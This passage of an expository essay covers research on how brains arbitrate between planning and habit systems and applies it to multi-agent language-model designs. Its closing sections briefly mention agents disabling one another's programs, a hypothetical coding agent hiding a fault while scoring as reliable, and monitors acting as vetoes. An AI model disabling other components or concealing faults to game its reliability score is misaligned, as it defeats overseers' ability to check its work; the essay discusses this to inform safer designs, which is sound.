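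The main evidence came from a 2005 experiment by Cisek and John Kalaska. Monkeys saw two possible targets in different colours and waited for a signal showing which one to reach for. During the wait, cells in the premotor cortex, an area that helps plan movement, were active for both directions. After the signal, activity for the correct direction grew and activity for the other fell. If the brain finished choosing a target before it started planning the reach, only the chosen direction would have been active there.

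In 2012, Cisek extended this into a theory of distributed consensus. Actions compete in several connected brain regions at once, with some regions comparing the values of outcomes and others comparing movements. A decision is complete once enough regions favour the same action. The first region to favour the winning action may differ from one decision to the next. Frontal areas and the basal ganglia can influence this process, but none of them always determines the result.

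David Thura and Cisek tested the role of the basal ganglia more directly in 2017. Monkeys watched tokens jump one at a time towards one of two targets and could guess at any moment which target would end up with more. Activity in the motor areas of the cortex followed the changing evidence for each target. The output of the basal ganglia did not follow the evidence, but it did reflect a growing urgency to decide. Thura and Cisek concluded that the basal ganglia help determine when an animal commits to a reach, but not which reach it makes.

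There is also evidence that the basal ganglia can influence the choice itself. In a 2012 experiment, Tai and colleagues let mice choose between a left and a right port for a reward while briefly activating cells in the striatum on one side of the brain. Activating one type of cell made mice choose the side opposite the stimulation more often, and activating another type had the reverse effect. This result and the recordings of where evidence accumulates could both be right, because recording cells and changing their activity test different things. The cortex may normally settle the choice between two reaches, even if a strong enough signal from the striatum can change it.

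The broadest recordings so far come from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups, which published a map of activity across the mouse brain in 2025. Twelve laboratories trained 139 mice to move a striped image to the centre of a screen by turning a small wheel. They recorded from 621,733 neurons in 279 brain areas. Signals about the image appeared first in visual areas, but signals about the coming choice built up in many regions, and activity related to movement was present almost everywhere.

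Distributed consensus would predict a map like this, but the map doesn't rule out a central selector, because any region that makes a decision can pass the result to the rest of the brain within a fraction of a second. Widespread activity may also reflect small preparatory movements, or copies of a motor command that help the brain anticipate what it will feel. To find out which regions the choice depends on, researchers need to disrupt them one by one before the animal commits to a choice.

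### When one hand opposes the other

Brain damage can disrupt selection so badly that a hand acts against its owner's intentions. People with alien hand syndrome may find that one hand reaches for nearby objects and won't let go, so they hold it down with the other. They usually know the hand is theirs but feel they aren't controlling it. This form of the syndrome often follows damage to the medial frontal lobe. One explanation is that seeing an object automatically prepares a grasp, which the damaged area would normally suppress. That fits Cisek's idea that the brain prepares actions it may never perform, although a faulty central gate could cause the same behaviour.

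In 2007, Assal and colleagues scanned one such patient whose left hand moved on its own after a stroke in the right parietal lobe, further back in the brain. When the patient moved the hand deliberately, a broad network was active. During unwanted movements, activity was largely confined to the hand's motor cortex. A movement can apparently begin without the agreement among many regions that a consensus theory might predict. However, one patient is limited evidence, and the damage may have changed how the remaining areas work.

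Conflict between the hands can also follow damage to the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. Surgeons sometimes cut it to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. Afterwards, a few patients have found one hand undoing what the other has just done, for example unbuttoning a shirt that the other has just buttoned. Each half of the brain mainly controls the opposite hand, so a natural explanation is that the two halves have selected incompatible actions and can no longer coordinate directly.

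These conflicts are most common soon after surgery and usually fade. The operation leaves the brainstem and other deep connections in place, and the two halves still share one body and see the results of each other's actions. These links seem to be enough for most everyday behaviour. The direct connection through the corpus callosum evidently helps prevent conflict, but people can learn to manage without it.

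### How divided is a split brain?

Experiments with these patients by Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga, starting in the 1960s, suggested a deeper division. Each hemisphere of the brain receives what a person sees on the opposite side of centre, and the left hemisphere usually controls speech. In one experiment, Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to a patient's left hemisphere and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. When he chose matching pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel. Asked why, he said the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The snowy scene had not reached the hemisphere that controlled his speech, so he explained his left hand's choice using the information that hemisphere had.

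The two choices did not conflict, since each hand matched the picture shown to the hemisphere that controlled it. The patient's explanation shows that a coherent self-report can be unreliable, because the part of his brain that produced speech had no access to the actual cause of the action he was explaining.

In 2017, Pinto and colleagues questioned the usual conclusion that cutting the corpus callosum leaves a person with two separate minds. They tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been cut. Both could report, in words or with either hand, whether something had appeared anywhere in their visual field and roughly where. But they could not compare two objects on opposite sides. The researchers described this as divided perception with undivided consciousness, since a person with two separate minds should not be able to use either hand to report objects on both sides.

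Volz, Gazzaniga and colleagues offered another explanation in 2018. Each half of the brain has some control over the hand on its own side, and one half can also cue the other through small movements of the eyes, face or body. If the left hemisphere detects that the eyes have moved towards something, the patient can report an object that this hemisphere has not seen. These cues convey a simple location more easily than the details needed to compare two shapes, which would account for the pattern that Pinto and colleagues found. Both sides accept that the patients can act in a unified way, but they disagree about whether this requires a single consciousness.

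Part of the disagreement may also come from how much of the connection surgeons cut. In 2025, Santander and colleagues used brain imaging to compare patients after complete and partial operations. Complete cuts greatly reduced coordinated activity between the two halves of the brain. But in patients who kept about a centimetre of fibres at the back of the corpus callosum, coordination was close to normal across the whole brain, including regions those fibres do not directly connect.

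## How brains weigh rival control systems, and whether agent designs can borrow it

Two systems in one brain can also disagree about what an action is worth. A commuter who has just moved house can plan a new route home, but may still turn towards the old address while talking to a friend. Psychologists attribute the new route to a planning system and the old turn to a habitual one. Research suggests that the brain gives more control to whichever system has been predicting better, a rule that designers of composite systems might copy.

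### What a habit stores

Reinforcement learning defines both systems precisely. A model-free learner stores one estimate of future reward for each action in each situation, and after each attempt it moves that estimate part of the way towards the result. If a rat values pressing a lever at 0.5, receives food worth 1 and moves its estimate a tenth of the way, the new estimate is 0.55. A model-based learner stores a map of what follows each action and calculates the action's value when it has to choose. If pressing the lever brings food nine times in ten and food is worth 1, the learner values a press at 0.9.

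When the food loses its value, the model-based learner multiplies 0.9 by 0 and stops pressing. The model-free learner's number doesn't record what the reward was, so it changes only after the rat presses again and the result is worse than expected.

Experimenters use this difference to find out which system controls a rat's behavior. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2020) describes the usual procedure. Researchers train hungry rats to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they make the food unappealing, for instance with an injection that makes the rats ill after eating it. They return the lever but deliver no food, so the rats can act only on what they already know. Rats trained for about four daily sessions press much less once they no longer want the food, while rats trained for about fifteen keep pressing.

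Brain damage can reverse both results. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stop pressing for unwanted food even after long training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, keep pressing even after short training. Apparently, each system can take over when the other is damaged.

Control can also pass from one system to another within seconds. In one experiment, hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When the researchers tested them on a full stomach, the rats kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less often.

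### Control goes to the less uncertain estimate

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, proposed a rule that would produce this pattern. Each system supplies an estimate of an action's value and a variance, which measures how uncertain the estimate is. Under this rule, the brain uses the estimate with the smaller variance, even if it is the lower one. The variance reflects ignorance of the action's average value, not chance in individual outcomes. Someone who knows a coin is fair can't predict the next toss but is certain that an even bet on it is worth nothing on average.

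Planning gets more out of a few experiences, because a new fact about one place on the map changes the value of every action that leads there. But each extra step the planner simulates adds error. A habit takes many repetitions to form and then needs no calculation that could go wrong. In simulations by Daw and colleagues, planning therefore controlled behaviour early in training, and habit later took over the lever press. Planning kept control of the last action before the food, which needs less simulation. It also kept control when two actions led to different foods, since the animal then had less practice with each.

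Rats show the same pattern, but this is a weak test because the theory was built to explain existing results. The evidence about the last action was also thin, because in the experiment Daw and colleagues used, the effect was significant only when they pooled the healthy rats with two groups that had brain lesions. They did make one prediction that could easily have been wrong. Rats often have to taste a devalued food before they stop working for it, and the theory implies that rats without a working habit system shouldn't need to.

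Daw and colleagues describe the two controllers as "pursuing identical rational ends". Their estimates differ, so it is sensible to favour whichever controller predicts better. The bookshop's two coders have conflicting instructions, since one was told to include every field and the other to remove personal details. Neither has made a wrong prediction, so their past accuracy can't show which instruction should take priority.

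### Picking a winner or taking an average

Daw and colleagues mention a softer alternative, in which the brain averages the estimates and gives the more certain one more weight. The usual weight is the estimate's precision, or 1 divided by its variance, as a share of the total. Suppose the rat is full, and the systems value a lever press as follows:

| System | Estimated value | Variance | Precision | Weight |
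|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Habit | 7 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

The winner-takes-all rule uses planning's estimate of 2 and discards the habit's estimate of 7. The weighted average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3, so the habit still makes the rat somewhat more inclined to press.

The rules differ most when the systems are about equally certain. If planning's variance is 1.0 and the habit's is 1.1, the first rule gives 2. If the variances swap, it gives 7, while the average moves only from 4.4 to 4.6. Averaging also reduces error. If the two systems make independent mistakes, the average in the table has a variance of 0.8, lower than either system's own. But averaging helps only with quantities, such as how often a rat presses a lever. It doesn't work for programs, because half of one joined to half of another won't run.

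### A running score in the scanner

In *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) looked for such a mixture in people. Participants in a brain scanner made two choices in a row to win tokens. The researchers varied how predictably the first choice led to the second stage, because a planner's model of the task is less useful when the task is unpredictable.

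Calculating full variances would take a lot of computation, which the habit system is meant to save. The model by Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty instead uses the planning system's recent errors in predicting the next stage and the habit system's recent errors in predicting reward. A system with few recent errors gets a high reliability score.

The scores set how fast control moves between the two systems. If P is planning's share of control, α the rate of movement towards planning and β the rate towards habit, each trial changes P by α(1 − P) − βP. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a share of 0.5 rises to 0.55 on the next trial and settles at two-thirds over later trials. A run of surprises about the next stage raises β, so planning gradually loses influence.

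The researchers calculated these scores for every trial and looked for brain areas whose activity varied with them. Activity in two regions near the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, varied with both systems' reliability and with the comparison between the two. When planning had more control, these regions were also more negatively coupled with areas that represent habitual values. Arbitration may therefore work by suppressing the habitual system while leaving planning alone.

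Imaging alone can't show that these regions set the balance between model-based and model-free control. Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, disrupted the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and found that people relied less on planning. Disrupting the left side had this effect only in people with low working-memory capacity. The disruption may have impaired planning itself and left arbitration intact, so the result confirms that the balance can shift but doesn't identify what normally shifts it.

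Task complexity also affects that balance, alongside reliability. Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, had 24 people play a similar game with either two or four options at the second stage. People planned more when they had more options, although the researchers had expected the harder version to push them towards habit. They fell back on habit only when the game was both complex and unpredictable.

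Experience in one environment can affect how much people plan in the next. Held (2025) gave 140 people a task with several starting points. For some, the starting point changed often, so it helped to apply what they had learned from one to another. These people planned more in a later test than people whose starting point had usually stayed the same.

### More systems, and the price of using them

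*Why and how the brain weights contributions from a mixture of experts* (O'Doherty and Lee, 2021) extends the idea from two systems to many. On this account, each system, or "expert", proposes a strategy, and the brain weights it by how reliable and simple the expert is relative to the others. A simple expert can therefore have more influence than a complex one that predicts equally well.

Some evidence suggests that one mechanism serves several kinds of expert. In *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* (2020), people could learn from their own results or from another person's advice. Arbitration between these sources involved part of the right prefrontal cortex that overlapped with the region found in 2014. *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis* (2024) adds "nonexperts" to the mixture, such as a tendency to repeat the last action. Giving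 such a controller some influence can still make sense when time is short, because it takes almost no computation to run.

Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, put the cost of mental effort into an equation. A control signal has an identity, such as "name the ink colour", and an intensity. Its expected value is

EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

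The sum covers every possible outcome, and each outcome's value includes the later opportunities it opens. The cost rises with the signal's intensity, and the brain chooses the signal with the highest total. The next table uses invented numbers and gives a wrong answer a value of zero.

| Effort | Chance of a correct answer | Cost | EVC if a correct answer is worth 10 | EVC if it is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
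| Low | 60% | 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.7 |
| Medium | 90% | 2 | 7.0 | −0.2 |
| High | 96% | 4 | 5.6 | −2.1 |

Medium effort is best for the larger reward and low effort for the smaller one. In experiments, people avoid mentally demanding tasks and sometimes give up a reward to escape them. Kool (2018) treats the competition between planning and habit as the same kind of trade-off, in which planning has to be worth its extra time and effort.

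Shenhav and colleagues propose that the anterior cingulate cortex selects a control signal and its strength, and that the lateral prefrontal cortex carries out the decision. In their account, conflict between responses is one of several signs, along with errors and pain, that more control is needed. The brain region is still in dispute, but the equation can be useful even if they have the wrong one. A recent experiment concluded that learning models explain activity in the anterior cingulate cortex better than a control model does. *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (2026) challenges the evidence behind that comparison, while *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* (2025) tries to combine the competing explanations in one model.

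### Are there really two systems?

Most of the human evidence comes from the two-step task. In one version, a player picks one of two spaceships. Spaceship A flies to the red planet 70% of the time and the blue planet 30% of the time, and spaceship B does the reverse. Suppose the player picks A, lands on the blue planet and finds treasure. A model-free learner will pick A again, because A led to a reward. A model-based learner will switch to B, which is more likely to return to the blue planet. People's choices usually look like a mixture of the two.

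In the original imaging study, *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (2011), Daw, Dolan and colleagues expected a signal in the ventral striatum to reflect only model-free learning. It reflected both model-free and model-based learning, in about the same proportions as people's choices did. The researchers concluded that the brain may not contain a separate model-free learner.

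In 2020, Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare questioned whether the behaviour was a mixture of habit and planning. When they gave people fuller instructions, almost all the apparent habit disappeared. They also showed that someone who only plans but misunderstands the game can make choices that look partly habitual. Other researchers still work with two systems. In a doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology, Ding reports three types of prediction error that guide arbitration between them.

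The rat experiments have a similar weakness. *Hierarchical Action Control* (2019) points out that, even without a habit, an animal may ignore a change in the food because it fails to recall what the lever produces or fails to act on what it recalls. In addition, well-trained rats ignore the change only while the lever delivers no food.

These objections weaken the claim that there are two separate systems more than they weaken the idea of weighting by reliability, which works for any number of predictors. But if the experiments can't identify which system produced a choice, they also can't measure precisely how the brain weighted each system.

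### A planner with brain-inspired parts

*Improving Planning with Large Language Models* (Mondal, Webb and Momennejad, 2023) describes a system whose components loosely match functions of the prefrontal cortex. The researchers built it because language models could often do each part of planning when asked separately but failed to combine the parts. For example, a model might suggest walking between two unconnected rooms and then correctly identify that no door joins them.

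The Modular Agentic Planner has six components, each a separately prompted language model. A decomposer sets an intermediate goal, and an actor proposes moves towards it. A monitor rejects moves that break the rules and explains why, so the actor can try again. A predictor describes where each permitted move would lead, and an evaluator estimates how many steps would then remain. An orchestrator determines when the system has reached a goal. On most tasks, the planner looked a couple of moves ahead this way before choosing one.

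The table compares it with GPT-4 reasoning step by step and several copies of GPT-4 debating the answer. Logistics involves moving goods by truck and plane. Mystery Blocksworld is a block-stacking puzzle with misleading names for everything, and StrategyQA asks questions such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop.

| Task | One model, step by step | Debate | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 17% | 16.2% | 24% |
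| Mystery Blocksworld | 10.6% | 7.3% | 27.4% |
| StrategyQA | 84.7% | Not tested | 87.7% |

On the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, the planner solved nearly seven times as many three-disc problems as GPT-4 did without examples. Mondal and colleagues then removed components one at a time. Removing the decomposer or the search lowered the score, but removing the monitor lowered it most. Without the monitor, 31% of the planner's moves broke the rules, compared with none with it.

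These results support dividing up the work, and the comparison with debate suggests that distinct roles helped more than extra copies. They are weaker evidence that the resemblance to a brain mattered. Search and subgoals have been standard in AI since the 1950s, and Mondal and colleagues say they added the monitor because language models break rules. They compare it to the anterior cingulate, but the conflict theory of that region concerns two responses that are active together, while the monitor checks one move against a list of rules. The planner also doesn't test arbitration by reliability, because no component gains or loses influence based on its record.

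One of the tasks resembles the rat experiments. The researchers described a building with rewards in two rooms, then changed the value of the rewards and asked for the best route. The planner did no better than GPT-4 given worked examples. A brain-like design should have helped here, because the main advantage of planning over habit is that it can respond flexibly when values change.

A later version appeared in *Nature Communications* in 2025. Easterbrook and Momennejad report in *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs* that the design substantially reduced hallucination. The detailed results above come from GPT-4, which is several generations old. Current models may check their own moves well enough to gain less from a separate monitor.

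### Weighting components by their record

An orchestrator could apply the reliability rule by scoring each component on results that something else can check, such as whether its code passed hidden tests. Suppose three reviewers must judge whether a change is safe. One is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, and they make independent mistakes. A simple majority is right 79% of the time, which is worse than the best reviewer's 90%. If both verdicts are equally likely beforehand, the best weight for a reviewer with accuracy p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). This gives 2.2 for the first reviewer and 0.4 for each of the others, so the first decides every case.

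This depends on knowing the accuracies, and short records are misleading. After 20 checked reviews each, the difference between a reviewer that is right 80% of the time and one that is right 90% of the time is smaller than its standard error. Ability also varies by type of work. Daw and colleagues' rule compares the systems separately for each action, and an orchestrator would likewise need separate scores for, say, database code and page design, with even fewer results behind each score.

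Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. With the earlier weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the variance of the average is 0.8 + 0.64ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two systems' errors. Once ρ exceeds about 0.31, the average is worse than the better estimate alone, and when ρ reaches 0.5, the best weight for the weaker system is zero. Agreement among five copies of a reviewer should therefore count for little more than one copy's judgment.

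Some neural networks learn to divide work among internal modules. Cook (2025) trained one with a penalty for sending tasks through complex modules, scaled to how well the network was performing. The network developed stable pathways that resembled the brain's use of different systems for simple and complex tasks. But training adjusted all the modules and the routing between them together, towards one objective. Language-model components from different companies, joined only by prompts, have not been trained together in this way.

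### Where the comparison breaks down

A brain's control systems share one body, so each disagreement has to end in one movement. A rat, for example, either presses a lever or doesn't. AI components can act at the same time on different machines, as the agents in Anthropic's migration experiment did when they disabled one another's programs. Giving a component a low weight, such as 0.2, doesn't by itself stop it from deleting a file. Weights affect what happens only if the scaffold makes every proposed action pass through a single point before it takes effect.

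A brain's systems also evolved together and learn from partly shared reward signals. Genes that build the habit system, for example, survive only if the whole animal reproduces. A designer can't assume that an agent system's components have this common interest. A coding agent whose goal is to hide a fault might predict test results perfectly and earn an excellent reliability score. Accurate predictions are evidence of skill but not of shared goals, and weighting systems by reliability works in brains partly because those systems differ mostly in skill.

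Components of an AI agent system can persuade one another in words, which the brain's habit system cannot do. An agent can say it is 99% sure, and in the failed debates studied by Pitre and colleagues, agents readily gave up correct answers. The brain's reliability scores are based on each system's errors rather than on claims the system makes about itself. An orchestrator can imitate this by ignoring stated confidence and collecting each component's answer before that component sees the others'.

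Weights suit estimates, such as how long a job will take or which of two designs will run faster, but limits set by the owner call for a veto, even when the weights are accurate. If a reviewer with a weight of 0.2 objects that a file contains gift addresses, a confident coder would outvote it. The monitor in the planner by Mondal and colleagues worked as a veto, and invalid moves fell to zero.

Control theory can help decide when a check is worthwhile. The table of effort levels applies unchanged if "medium effort" means sending code to a reviewer. A review that takes 1.5 more units of effort and raises the chance of success from 60% to 90% is worthwhile when success is worth 10 units, but not when it is worth 2. The orchestrator has to include harm to other people when it calculates that value, or it will skip reviews whose benefits go to others.

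The devaluation experiment may carry over to agents better than any theory built on it. Suppose the bookshop's agents have produced hundreds of files with customers' phone numbers, because a courier needed them, and the owner then says she no longer wants the numbers. A tester could make that statement the only change, give no feedback on the results, and see which components still include the numbers. Any that do may be following a saved procedure instead of the owner's current wishes. As with the rats, there are other explanations, so the tester should first check that the owner's statement reached the component's context.
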